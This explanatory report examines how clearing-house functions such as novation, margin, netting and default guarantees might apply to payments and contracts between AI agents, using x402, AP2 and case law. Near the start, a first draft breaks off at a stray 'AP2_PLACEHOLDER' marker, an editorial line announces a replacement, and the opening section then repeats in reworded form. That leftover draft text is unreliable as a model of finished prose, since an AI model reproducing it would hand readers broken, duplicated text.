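# Novation, netting and guarantees: applying the functions of derivatives clearing to transactions between AI agents

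## Clearing houses and the transactions agents make

A central counterparty (CCP) is a financial institution that stands between the two sides of a trade, becoming the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. It cancels offsetting trades to work out what each member owes, collects collateral, and keeps paying the other members when one fails. CCPs developed around derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of sugar or oil, or an interest rate. After Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in 2008, the G20 governments agreed to move standardised derivatives into central clearing. By the end of 2018, CCPs were counterparties to about 76% of single-currency interest rate swaps by volume, according to Banque de France's *Central counterparties* (2020).

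AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions such as hiring, selling and paying with limited human supervision, have begun to trade. An agent's deployer, the person or company that runs it and on whose behalf it acts, worries as any merchant does that the other side may take the money and not deliver, or take delivery and not pay. A central body, or hub, might do for agents some of what a central counterparty (CCP) does for traders. No institution appears to do all of this for agents yet, so the evidence on whether one could comes from finance, decentralised lending, agent payment protocols, simulations and economic theory.

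### The life of a cleared trade

In the 19th century a French clearing house, the Caisse de Liquidation, was already stepping between the buyers and sellers of sugar futures, and sugar still makes a simple example. Suppose that firm X agrees to buy 500 tonnes from firm Y, for delivery in three months, at $500 a tonne. (The firms and their figures are invented.)

The trading platform passes the trade to the CCP, which records it. Novation follows: two new contracts replace the one between X and Y and discharge it. Y now sells 500 tonnes to the CCP, and the CCP sells 500 tonnes to X at the same price. X no longer has to care whether Y is solvent, only whether the CCP is. (Some CCPs reach the same position by a slightly different legal route.)

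Later that day X sells 200 tonnes to firm Z, also at $500. Without a CCP, X would have to take 500 tonnes from Y, pass 200 on to Z, and rely on both to keep their word. Because the CCP is X's counterparty in both trades, it can offset them, leaving X with a single purchase of 300 tonnes. Multilateral netting does the same across all members, replacing the sums they owe one another with one net sum per member.

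The price can move a lot in three months, and throughout that time the CCP has an exposure to each member, which is the amount it could lose if that member fails to meet its obligations. The CCP therefore collects margin in two parts. The first, initial margin, covers possible future losses. X might post $9,000, the CCP's estimate of what it could lose between X's failure and the sale of X's position to somebody else. EU rules, as Banque de France sets them out, require initial margin to cover this loss with a probability of at least 99%, or 99.5% for derivatives traded outside an exchange. The rules assume the sale takes two days for exchange-listed derivatives and five for the rest.

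Variation margin settles losses that have already occurred. If sugar falls to $490 the next day, X has lost $10 on each of 300 tonnes and pays the CCP $3,000. Z pays $2,000 on its 200 tonnes. The CCP passes the $5,000 to Y, whose contract to sell at $500 has become more valuable. The CCP collects and pays variation margin at least once a day, and more often when prices jump.

If no one defaults, the trade ends in settlement, the final transfer of money and, if the contract provides for delivery, of sugar. Clearing is everything that happens between the agreement and that transfer: recording the trade, netting, collecting margin and dealing with defaults. The sugar trade is in clearing for three months, whereas a purchase in a shop settles immediately and needs no clearing.

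Now suppose that X fails. The price drops to $480, and X owes another $3,000 but does not pay. The CCP receives only $2,000, from Z, but still pays Y the full $5,000 on time. It is also committed to buy 300 tonnes from Y with nobody to sell them to. By the time it finds a new buyer, the price is $470. Measured from $490, the last price at which X paid up, the CCP has lost $20 on each of 300 tonnes, or $6,000. X's initial margin covers that, and the CCP returns the remaining $3,000 to X's estate. At $450 the loss would have been $12,000, and the CCP would have drawn the missing $3,000 from a series of further resources, called the default waterfall, and still paid Y on time.

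Some clearing houses don't give Y this protection. In the older and narrower sense of the term, a clearing house only calculates net balances. Seven Scottish banks set one up in Edinburgh to work out each day what they owed one another, and when London's opened in 1773, 31 of the City's 36 banks joined. If X had failed in such a clearing house, Y would have known exactly how much X owed but would still have had to collect it from X. The Chicago Board of Trade's clearing house of 1883 also issued margin calls and settled contracts, but it never became a party to them. Some modern CCPs, by contrast, guarantee trades without calculating net balances. A hub for agents could therefore offer netting, margin or a guarantee without the other two.

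### What agents buy and sell

Most of the purchases on record are calls to a service, priced per call. Merit Systems' *x402* (2026), a guide from the company behind the payment index x402scan, gives typical examples, mostly of data and computing: looking up a company or a property, running one prompt through a hosted model, rendering a video, scraping a website, reading one article. Some agents also delegate whole tasks to other agents. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, from a little-known tracking site, put the number of such jobs on the blockchain Base at 413,569 in October 2026, and the all-time total settled between agents at about $1.0 million.

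Promises of future work are the hardest to observe. A blockchain records payments, but not one agent's promise to write something for another by next week. Escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the payment until a stated condition is met, leaves a partial trace. ASPERN counted 17,831 escrows between agents on the Cardano blockchain since June 2025, of which 156 were still open. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, lists ERC-8183, an escrow for agents' jobs on Ethereum, as an emerging standard. All of these transactions have a payment leg, which is the money owed, and a performance leg, which is the work, data or access owed in return.

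Two open protocols come up often. x402 lets software pay for a web resource as part of requesting it, usually in a stablecoin (a digital token whose value tracks a currency such as the dollar). The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses cryptographically signed records to prove that a user authorised what an agent is buying.

x402 standardises how a server asks for payment and how a client shows that it has paid. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, stresses that it is not a payment system itself. Coinbase developed it and has handed it to a foundation that the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in July. The money usually moves through a facilitator, a company that relays the buyer's signed authorisation to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee. A facilitator stands in the middle in a technical sense only. As Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, describe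 the role, it forwards an authorised transfer to the named seller and never returns funds; it does not become a party to the purchase. Settlement normally follows within seconds, one payment at a time. Circle also runs a service that gathers many signed authorisations into one settlement, since payments of less than a cent would otherwise not be worth making.

AP2 deals with authority. Under AP2_PLACEHOLDER

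The draft above broke off at a stray marker. The complete section follows and replaces it.

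## Clearing houses and the transactions agents make

A central counterparty (CCP) is a financial institution that stands between the two sides of a trade, becoming the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. It calculates what each member owes after offsetting trades cancel out, collects collateral, and keeps paying the other members when one of them fails. CCPs developed around derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of sugar or oil, or an interest rate. After Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in 2008, the G20 governments agreed to move standardised derivatives into central clearing. By the end of 2018, CCPs were clearing about 76% of single-currency interest rate swaps by volume, according to Banque de France's *Central counterparties* (2020).

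AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as hiring, selling and paying with limited human supervision, have also begun to trade. An agent's deployer, the person or company that runs it and on whose behalf it acts, has the same worry as any merchant, that the other side may not deliver after being paid or may not pay after delivery. A central body, or hub, might do for agents some of what a central counterparty (CCP) does for traders. No institution appears to perform all of these functions for agents yet, so the evidence on whether one could comes from finance, decentralised lending, the protocols agents use to pay, simulations and economic theory.

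### The life of a cleared trade

In the 19th century a French clearing house, the Caisse de Liquidation, was already stepping between the buyers and sellers of sugar futures, and sugar still makes a simple example. Suppose that firm X agrees to buy 500 tonnes from firm Y, for delivery in three months, at $500 a tonne. (The firms and their figures are fictional.)

The trading platform passes the trade to the CCP, which records it. Novation follows: two new contracts replace the one between X and Y and discharge it. Y now sells 500 tonnes to the CCP, and the CCP sells 500 tonnes to X at the same price. X no longer has to care whether Y is solvent, only whether the CCP is. (Some CCPs reach the same position by a slightly different legal route.)

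Later that day X sells 200 tonnes to firm Z, also at $500. Without a CCP, X would have to take 500 tonnes from Y, deliver 200 to Z, and rely on both to keep their word. But the CCP is X's counterparty in both trades and can offset them, leaving X with a single position, a purchase of 300 tonnes. Multilateral netting does the same across all members, replacing the sums they owe one another with one net sum per member.

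The price can move a lot in three months, and during that time the CCP has an exposure to each member, which is the amount it would lose if that member failed to meet its obligations. The CCP therefore collects margin. Initial margin covers possible future losses. For example, X might post $9,000, the CCP's estimate of what it could lose between X's failure and the sale of X's position. According to Banque de France, EU rules require initial margin to cover this loss with a probability of at least 99%, or 99.5% for derivatives traded outside an exchange. The assumed time for the sale is two days for exchange-listed derivatives and five for the rest.

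Variation margin settles losses already incurred. If sugar falls to $490 the next day, X has lost $10 on each of 300 tonnes and pays the CCP $3,000. Z pays $2,000 on its 200 tonnes. The CCP passes the whole $5,000 to Y, whose contract to sell at $500 has become more valuable. The CCP collects and passes on these payments at least once a day, and more often when prices jump.

If nobody defaults, the trade ends in settlement, the final transfer of money and, if the contract requires delivery, sugar. Clearing is everything done between the agreement and settlement, including recording the trade, netting, collecting margin and dealing with defaults. The sugar trade is in clearing for three months, whereas a cash purchase in a shop settles immediately and needs no clearing.

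Now suppose the price drops to $480 and X fails to pay the further $3,000 it owes. The CCP receives only $2,000, from Z, but still pays Y the full $5,000 it owes. It is also committed to buying 300 tonnes from Y and has nobody to sell them to, so it looks for a new buyer, and by the time it finds one the price is $470. Measured from $490, the last price at which X paid what it owed, the CCP has lost $20 on each of the 300 tonnes, or $6,000. X's initial margin covers the loss, and the CCP returns the remaining $3,000 to X's estate. At $450 the loss would have been $12,000, and the $3,000 not covered by X's margin would have come from further resources, used in a fixed order called the default waterfall.

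Not every clearing house gives Y this protection. In the older and narrower sense of the term, a clearing house only calculates net balances. Seven Scottish banks set one up in Edinburgh to work out each day what they owed one another, and when London's opened in 1773, 31 of the City's 36 banks joined. If X had failed in such a house, Y would have known exactly how much X owed but would still have had to collect it from X. The Chicago Board of Trade's clearing house of 1883 also issued margin calls and settled contracts, but it never became a party to them. Some modern CCPs, by contrast, guarantee trades without calculating net balances. A hub for agents could therefore offer netting, margin or a guarantee without the other two.

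### What agents buy and sell

Many of the recorded purchases are calls to services that charge per call. Merit Systems' *x402* (2026), a guide from the company behind the payment index x402scan, gives typical examples: looking up a company or a property, running one prompt through a hosted model, rendering a video, scraping a website, and reading one article. Some agents also delegate whole tasks to other agents. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, from a little-known tracking site, put the number of such jobs on the blockchain Base at 413,569 in October 2026, and the all-time total settled between agents at about $1.0 million.

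Promises of future work are harder to see than payments, because a blockchain records that money moved but not that one agent has agreed to write something for another by next week. Escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the payment until the seller meets a stated condition, leaves a partial record of such promises. ASPERN counted 17,831 escrows between agents on the Cardano blockchain since June 2025, of which 156 were still open. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, lists ERC-8183, an escrow for agents' jobs on Ethereum, among the emerging standards. All of these transactions have a payment leg (the money owed) and a performance leg (the work, data or access owed in return).

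The two most important protocols here, x402 and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), are both open. x402 lets software pay for a web resource as part of requesting it, usually in a stablecoin (a digital token that tracks a currency such as the dollar). AP2 uses cryptographically signed records to prove that a user authorised what an agent is buying.

x402 standardises how a server asks for payment and how a client shows that it has paid; Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, stresses that it is not a payment system itself. Coinbase developed it and has handed it to a foundation that the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in July. The money usually moves through a facilitator, a company that relays the buyer's signed authorisation to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee. That puts the facilitator in the middle only in a technical sense. As Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic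 Is Agentic Commerce?*, describe the role, it forwards an authorised transfer to the named seller and never returns funds. It does not take on the seller's obligation, as a CCP would. Payments normally settle within seconds, one at a time, though Circle also runs a service that gathers many signed authorisations into one settlement to make payments below a cent economical.

According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the user authorizes a purchase by signing a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which covers how it may pay. If the user won't be present for the purchase, the mandates start out open, with conditions attached (these shoes, once they cost less than $100), and the agent closes them when it finds a match. The signed mandates serve as evidence in a dispute. An agent can use AP2 for authorization and x402 for payment in the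 same purchase.

### How small the payments are

x402 payments settle on public blockchains, so outsiders can count them. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) counted them for the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives a lower, adjusted total and early figures for the Machine Payments Protocol, a rival to x402 that Stripe and Tempo built. The mean in the table is the total value divided by the number of payments.

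| Count | Coverage | Payments | Value | Mean payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit Systems | x402, all time to 11 July 2026 | 191.5 million | $52.1 million | 27 cents |
| Hodge | x402 on three blockchains, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| Ling and colleagues | x402 on Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| Visa | x402 since May 2025, adjusted | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
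| Visa | Machine Payments Protocol, first weeks from March 2026 | 115,000 | $25,000 | 22 cents |

The typical payment is even smaller than these means, because a minority of larger transfers raises them. The analysis firm Chainalysis found that more than 87% of x402 payments on Base were for ten cents or less, according to wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*.

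Much of the traffic is not trade between independent parties. Ling and colleagues traced who had funded each wallet and where its receipts went. About 21% of the payments on Base came from wallets paying themselves or from closed loops in which no money left the group. Another 64% passed between wallets with a common funder or a similar link. Some of this may be a legitimate platform's internal bookkeeping, and Ling and colleagues do not call it fake, but it is not evidence that agents are buying from strangers. Only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service in the public catalogue from outside that service's own cluster of wallets. Independent trade could be much higher, since many sellers never list themselves.

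Hodge instead estimated how much of the money came from agents rather than ordinary scripts. After he removed self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, $25.6 million remained. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or $150,000 to $1.9 million over about sixteen months, appeared to come from agents. His tests classify a buyer that always pays the same price as a script, so they miss any agent that buys one thing repeatedly, and he concedes that the range may be too low.

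Some published totals are much larger. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) attributes almost all of that August total to a single bridge, a service that moves funds between blockchains. Totals also depend heavily on which transfers are counted. Ling and colleagues got $772 million when they counted every transfer on Base with the same technical form as an x402 payment, but $44 million when they counted only those that known facilitators had relayed.

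### Four agents and a research report

When a purchase of a few cents fails, the loss can be much larger than the price, because other agents' transactions may depend on it. For example, suppose four agents each have a different deployer. Agent A, acting for a manufacturer, commissions a market study from agent B for $100, due on Friday. B does the research, buying data from agent C for $30 and computing from agent D for $20.

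A has an agreement only with B, and may not know that C and D exist. If C's data are wrong, B's study is wrong too, and the manufacturer may build a product nobody wants, at a cost far above the $100 it paid and the $30 C received. If B fails, A has no study, and C and D may not be paid for what they have already supplied.

### Five conditions that clearing relies on

The CCP could clear the sugar trade because the obligation was standard and had a current price, another party could perform it, the CCP could verify a failure to perform, and the party that owed the obligation could bear a loss.

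Sugar futures for a given delivery month are interchangeable, so X's sale to Z cancelled part of its purchase from Y. Regulators also look for standardization when they make clearing mandatory. The EU's duty to clear interest rate swaps covers only swaps in a single currency, without option clauses, and with a notional amount (the sum used to calculate interest) that is constant or changes predictably. Among the four agents, D sells the most interchangeable product, provided that it sells computing hours on a common type of processor. B's study is specific to a question that A's deployer asked, so a study that B owes another client cannot replace it.

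Variation margin also depends on a current price. The CCP could calculate on the second day that X had lost exactly $3,000, because other people were trading the same sugar. On Wednesday B's study is half written, and nobody is quoting a price for it. One could estimate its value from what another agent would charge to finish it, or from what A would pay for it as it stands, but the two estimates may be far apart. Data and computing have price lists, though a listed price is only an offer. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 listings for Base in x402's main catalogue. Those listings led to only 811 distinct recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned at least $10.

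When X failed, any solvent trader could take over its 300 tonnes, but this had to happen quickly because X's initial margin covered only a few days of falling prices. If D's machines go down, B may be able to rent the same computing elsewhere within minutes. C is harder to replace if it alone holds the data. Whoever takes over from B needs B's notes, C's data and a clear idea of what A wanted, all before Friday. A substitute listed in a catalogue may no longer be in business. When Ling and colleagues tried one address at each of 910 listed hosts, only 474 replied with a request for payment.

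X's failure was easy to establish because the money had not arrived when the margin call fell due. An agent's failure can be just as clear, as when D's machine never starts. But suppose B delivers the study on Friday, at the right length, and half of its sources do not support its claims. An evaluator, which can be a person, a program or a model, has to read the study and decide whether it meets the agreement with A. The payment record cannot show whether it does, because the same transfer appears on the blockchain whether the study is good or worthless. An AP2 mandate helps by showing what the user authorised, but the evaluator still has to judge the work.

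Finally, the party bound must have something to lose. X had posted $9,000 and had a firm's assets behind it. CCPs choose members by solvency and credit rating, among other criteria, and Banque de France notes that French law allows only certain kinds of legal persons to be members, chiefly banks and investment firms. An agent has only what its deployer has put in its wallet. If B fails with $40 in its wallet, only $40 can be recovered from it, and the rest of the loss falls on B's deployer or stays with the parties B let down. To recover anything from the deployer, those parties must find out who it is. Public registries let people declare that they own an agent's address, but Hodge points out that nobody verifies the declarations and most participants do not make one.

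## Novation, or making the hub a party to every contract

Novation had made the CCP Y's buyer in the sugar trade, so Y could collect from the CCP after X failed. A hub that gave agents the same protection would have to take on whatever the failed agent had promised, which might be money, computing time or a piece of research.

### What novation requires

Novation replaces one contract with another and, as Open Risk Manual's *Novation* defines it, needs the consent of all the affected parties. At a CCP, the contract between X and Y ends when the two new ones begin, and neither firm has any further claim on the other under it. Steigerwald (2013), in *Central Counterparty Clearing*, says that novation requires the original contract to be binding and the parties to intend to replace it. Without that intention, the old contract survives alongside the new one. Tanega and Savi (2017), in *Central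 Clearing Counterparties for OTC-Users*, add that the new contracts must be enforceable too. Traders accept the market's rules when they join it, rather than negotiating these terms for each trade, and those rules generally fix when novation happens.

Other arrangements bring in a third party without putting it between the two sides. If Y assigned its contract to a bank, the bank would acquire Y's right to be paid, generally without needing X's consent, but Y would still owe X the sugar. Novation also transfers Y's duties, which is why X has to agree to it. (The World Federation of Exchanges' *The Role of CCPs* uses "assigned" for how a trade reaches the CCP, but the process it describes is novation.) Y could also sell through an agent in the legal sense, which the law firm Thomson Geer defines as someone authorised to affect a principal's legal relations with third parties. The contract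 would then be between X and Y alone. If a bank guaranteed X's debt, it would owe Y money only if X failed to pay, and the contract between X and Y would remain in force throughout.

In an open-offer system, the CCP offers in advance to enter any trade that meets its conditions. As soon as X and Y agree on terms, each has a contract with the CCP, so there is no first contract to replace. According to Banque de France, Eurex Clearing in Germany works this way, while LCH SA in France uses novation. The practical difference is that the guarantee starts at the moment of the trade under open offer, whereas under novation it starts when the CCP receives the trade. If the connection between the trading platform and the CCP fails before the CCP receives a trade for novation, X and Y are still exposed to each other. Novation can also be undone. According to ASX's *Novation description*, the Australian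 clearing house can remove some trades before netting, generally by 7 p.m. on the day of the trade, which usually puts the original parties back in a direct contract.

Open offer looks like the better fit for agents that agree and pay within seconds, because they would have little use for a guarantee that begins hours later. But open offer commits the hub before it has seen the agreement, so the hub would have to describe in advance every agreement it was willing to enter. It could easily describe an hour on a given type of processor, but describing a market study in advance would be close to impossible.

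### The matched book

Immediately after novation, the CCP has promised X exactly what Y has promised the CCP. If the market price of sugar is P dollars a tonne, the CCP's contract to buy 500 tonnes from Y at $500 is worth 500 × (P − 500) dollars to it, and its contract to sell them to X is worth 500 × (500 − P). The two add up to zero at any price. Tanega and Savi call this a matched book. If X fails, the second contract is worth nothing to the CCP, and it loses $500 for every dollar by which the price falls below $500. (This leaves out margin and X's later sale to Z.)

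A matched book doesn't protect a CCP against default. Steigerwald compares the CCP with a dealer who buys from a hedge fund and sells the same thing to a second dealer. Price changes don't affect the dealer in the middle as long as both of the others perform. A CCP is in the same position, but it expects to be, so it collects collateral and sets risk limits.

A hub that novated the contract for B's market study would also have a matched book, since B would owe the study to the hub and the hub would owe it to A. But the hub could still lose money without anyone defaulting. Suppose A rejects the study because half of its sources don't support its claims, while B says it meets the brief. If the evaluator for A's contract sides with A and the evaluator for B's contract sides with B, the hub has to pay B $100 that it can't collect from A. To prevent this, the hub would need both contracts to name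 the same evaluator and make that evaluator's decision final.

### Who the parties are when agents agree

Novation needs parties who can consent, and an AI agent can't be one. It has no legal personality, meaning it can't hold rights or owe duties in its own name. When A commissions a study from B, the contract is between the manufacturer that deploys A and B's deployer.

Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute for US states, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. According to the official comment, the intention a contract requires comes from programming and using the machine, and an electronic agent is a tool of the person who employs it. The drafters foresaw programs that might learn and rewrite their own instructions, and they left courts to interpret the definition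 of "electronic agent" accordingly.

The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) took a similar view in *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute over cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at prices far from the market price. The trading platform, Quoine, had cancelled the trades and argued that a mistake made them invalid. The court held that a contract formed when one algorithm accepted the other's offer, although neither trader knew about it at the time. To decide whether B2C2 had exploited a mistake, the court considered what its programmer knew from the writing of the program until the trade, and found no unconscionable conduct.

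That reasoning covers deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. An agent built on a language model generally doesn't, and nobody has written its decisions down in advance. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses whose knowledge would count in such a case. Browne Jacobson's *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law* describes a similar gap. With older automated ordering systems, liability clearly rests with whoever set the parameters, but an agent may produce results that no human anticipated or authorised.

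Deployers have had little success blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger to apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days of buying the ticket, although the airline didn't allow applications after travel. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the case supports holding deployers responsible for what their agents tell people, but it doesn't settle when an agent's agreement becomes a contract.

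English lawyers explain the deployer's position in two ways. The law firm Pinsent Masons relies on the law of agency, under which a contract is binding only if the agent acted within its actual or apparent authority. *Artificial acceptance*, by the law firm Cripps, treats the AI as a tool, so its user accepts the risk that comes with its partial autonomy. On the first view, the manufacturer might escape an agreement that A had no authority to make, and the hub would then have no binding contract to replace. If the hub had already promised B the $100, it would have nobody to collect the money from. A hub could protect itself by refusing to novate without a mandate of the kind AP2 provides, or by requiring every deployer that joins to take responsibility for whatever its agent accepts.

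Law reform is at an early stage. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper for England and Wales, includes separate legal personality for AI among its options. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports that the commission did not think it clear that any current system warranted legal personality, but expected interest in the idea to grow if the technology advanced quickly. In the EU, Bertuzzi's *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts* (2025) describes options that include adopting the UN's model law or issuing voluntary contract terms. An expert group will now help draft such terms, according to the European Commission's *Innovative technologies and data contracts*.

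Opinions differ on how much the law must change to accommodate AI agents. Zhai (2026), in *Autonomous systems*, argues that existing contract law is flexible enough to handle agents' legal status, the validity of their contracts and their unexpected outputs. Vaughn's *AAA Warns Existing Law Cannot Handle Agent Commerce* reports that the American Arbitration Association considers existing law fundamentally ill-equipped for agents, though the association sells dispute resolution and so has a commercial interest. Courts have usually adapted old doctrines to new technology one case at a time, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) leaves open whether that will be enough for agents.

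A hub could avoid much of this uncertainty by admitting deployers as members and having them sign its rules. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, would rather do without legal parties and rely on escrow run by a program on a blockchain. Such a program can pay out what it holds, but it can't take on a legal obligation to deliver a service such as a market study.

### Four promises a hub might take over

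After novation, the hub has to perform if the member on the other side doesn't. Tanega and Savi say this is practical only for derivatives with standard terms, a current price and enough trading volume to pay for the clearing. They divide derivatives into four classes and conclude that only the simplest contracts, and only those with standard maturity dates, met these conditions in 2017.

The parties must also not care who performs the contract. Nineteenth-century commodity traders formed clearing rings, groups whose members agreed to accept one another's contracts. A trader in the middle could then drop out and leave the other two to deal with each other. A trader who cared which member delivered the goods would not join a ring.

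An unpaid invoice meets both requirements. If C has delivered its data and B owes C $30, due at the end of the month, the hub can pay C and collect from B. C has no reason to prefer B's money to the hub's. B has slightly more to lose, since C might have given B an extra week to pay and the hub probably wouldn't.

An hour of standard computing can qualify too, once someone has defined the standard. If D fails, the hub can rent a replacement and charge D for any difference in price. Commodity markets once had a similar problem because goods varied in quality and quantity. According to Tanega and Savi, clearing houses dealt with it by setting common standards. A standard for computing would have to specify the processor, the memory and probably the machine's location. If C's licence forbids B to send the data abroad, B can't use a replacement machine in another country to process it.

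The hub can't write B's market study, and it would have to pay whatever a substitute asked to finish it by Friday. The manufacturer may have wanted B specifically, perhaps for its knowledge of the industry, so a substitute's study could be worth less even if it met the written brief. Novation would also make changes harder, even if B performed well. If A wanted to add a competitor to the study on Wednesday, the hub would have to change both contracts. The hub could credibly promise only money if the study doesn't arrive, and it could do that with a guarantee, without becoming a party to the contract.

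Access to confidential data is the worst candidate for novation. Suppose C lets B search customer records that only C holds, on condition that B shows them to nobody else. The hub couldn't supply the records, and C agreed only because it trusted B's deployer. Novation would make the hub C's licensee and B the hub's licensee, so C would have granted rights over its records to a body it never chose and would have no contract with B's deployer to enforce. If B leaked the records, the hub could compensate C but couldn't make them secret again.

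### General contractors and resellers

Some businesses already contract with both the buyer and the suppliers of work. A general contractor promises an owner a finished building and hires subcontractors for the wiring and the roof. The owner normally has no contract with the electrician, and if the wiring is faulty, the general contractor must fix it. Agent B is in the same position, since it sells A a study and buys data from C and computing from D.

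The contractor can make that promise because it chose the electrician, can inspect the wiring and knows other electricians. It also charges enough to cover some of what may go wrong. A CCP chooses its members but not their trades, and it takes on each eligible trade at the price the two sides agreed. A hub that behaved like a contractor would need to understand every job and could accept only as many as it could supervise.

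A reseller that acts as the seller of record needs less expertise. It sells a supplier's product in its own name, takes the payment and handles refunds, while a second contract obliges the supplier to provide the product. If the product doesn't work, the reseller typically refunds the price rather than making a replacement, then tries to recover the money from the supplier. If its terms limit the customer to a refund, it can lose no more than the price on each sale, so it can carry a large catalogue. This would suit calls costing a few cents, and it would protect buyers better than an x402 facilitator does, since facilitators never return funds. It would help the manufacturer much less, because a $100 refund may be small compared with the cost of launching a product nobody wants.

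Strictly speaking, neither business novates anything. Each is a party from the start, as a CCP is under open offer.

### Taking over only the payment

A well-funded hub can always supply money, so it might take over the payment leg and leave the work to A and B. The parties would replace their contract with three promises: B owes A the study, the hub owes B $100, and A owes the hub $100. B would no longer depend on the manufacturer's ability to pay. The hub would owe only money, which makes its obligations easier to net, and it could verify a missed payment without reading a study.

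A promised its $100 in return for B's work, so under an ordinary contract it can usually refuse to pay if the study never arrives, and withhold at least part of the price if the study is seriously defective. Novation ends the original debt, and A's right to withhold payment ends with it unless the new contracts preserve that right. Otherwise, A owes the hub $100 whatever B delivers, and has to pursue B separately. Assignment would protect A better, because someone who acquires a debt by assignment can generally claim no more than the original creditor could, so A could still object that the study was bad.

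Suppose the study is worthless. Without a hub, A keeps its $100. If the hub's right to payment is unconditional, A pays the $100 and then has to recover it from B. If A can't find B's deployer and B has only $40 in its wallet, A is at least $60 worse off than without the hub.

Commercial law sometimes deliberately separates payment from performance. Someone who buys a promissory note in good faith can often collect from the person who signed it, even if the goods it paid for were faulty. This makes notes easier to trade, but it can leave the signer paying for goods that don't work. US rules have restricted the practice in consumer credit since the 1970s.

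The hub could instead pay B only after A, or an evaluator, has accepted the study. A would keep its right to withhold payment, and the hub would protect B against the manufacturer's insolvency but not against a dispute over quality. A could still reject good work to avoid paying for it, as it could without a hub. The amount the hub owed would also be uncertain until somebody had judged the study, which is the problem that taking only the payment leg was meant to avoid.

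The simplest solution is to novate the debt after A accepts the work. By then the $100 is an ordinary invoice, and A can dispute little except defects found later, such as invented sources. The hub's rules could require A to pay the hub despite such defects and claim against B for them. B would be protected between acceptance and payment, which could be valuable to an agent that invoices its clients monthly. This protection would be worth almost nothing for x402 purchases, which normally settle within seconds and leave hardly any debt to novate.

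## Multilateral netting of what agents owe one another

A hub that took over agents' accepted invoices would soon hold many small debts, some in opposite directions. It could net these debts instead of collecting each one, because the multilateral netting CCPs use works for any group whose members owe one another money in the same currency on the same day.

### From gross debts to net positions

Suppose that the four agents from the market study have worked for one another for a month and now have unpaid invoices, all due on the same day. (These debts are invented too, and separate from the earlier ones.)

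| Agent | Owes A | Owes B | Owes C | Owes D | Total it owes | Total others owe it | Net position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | $100 | – | – | $100 | $80 | −$20 |
| B | – | – | $90 | – | $90 | $120 | +$30 |
| C | $80 | – | – | $30 | $110 | $90 | −$20 |
| D | – | $20 | – | – | $20 | $30 | +$10 |
| Total | $80 | $120 | $90 | $30 | $320 | $320 | $0 |

An agent's net position is what the others owe it minus what it owes them. The positions add up to zero because every debt is also somebody's claim. If the agents paid every invoice separately, $320 would change hands. With a hub, A and C each pay in $20, and the hub pays $30 to B and $10 to D. No arrangement can settle these debts with less than $40, since B and D together must gain $40.

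Most of the saving comes from cycles. A owes B, B owes C and C owes A, and the smallest of the three debts is $80. Taking $80 off each removes $240 of debt and leaves every agent's net position unchanged. B now owes C only $10, which is the smallest debt in a second cycle, from B to C to D and back to B. Taking $10 off each debt in that cycle removes another $30. The remaining debts total $50: A owes B $20, C owes D $20, and D owes B $10.

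No cycles are left, and the last $10 of the saving comes from shortening a chain. D would have received $20 from C and passed $10 of it to B. Instead, the hub pays B directly out of what C pays in. B used to rely on D for that $10 and now relies on C, or on the hub if the hub guarantees payment.

The choice of cycles can also affect who relies on whom for payment. Cancelling $70 around the first cycle and $20 around the other would have removed the same $270, but A would have owed B $30 instead of $20.

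### If A fails before settlement

Suppose A fails on the morning the invoices fall due and cannot pay its $20. If the hub has novated the debts, it collects $20 from C, covers the missing $20 from A's collateral or its own funds, and pays B and D their full $40.

A hub that only calculates net positions has $20 to distribute and two members expecting $40 in total. It could pay each member half of what it expected, so that B loses $15 and D loses $5, although A never owed D anything. Or it could unwind A's transactions, which means removing all of A's debts and claims and recalculating. B then owes C $90 and can expect only $20, from D, so its net position changes from +$30 that morning to −$70. If B can't find the $70, C may fail to pay as well.

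Without a hub, the agents settle directly, and what each can pay depends on what the others pay it. Eisenberg and Noe (2001) solved this circular problem with a clearing vector, a list of the total each member pays. A member pays its debts in full if it can. Otherwise it pays out everything it has, dividing it among its creditors in proportion to what it owes them. In symbols, member i pays

pᵢ = min(Lᵢ, eᵢ + Σⱼ (Lⱼᵢ / Lⱼ) pⱼ)

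where Lᵢ is the total that i owes, eᵢ is the money it has from outside the group, and Lⱼᵢ is what member j owes it. Members with no debts drop out of the sum. A solution always exists, and under mild conditions there is only one.

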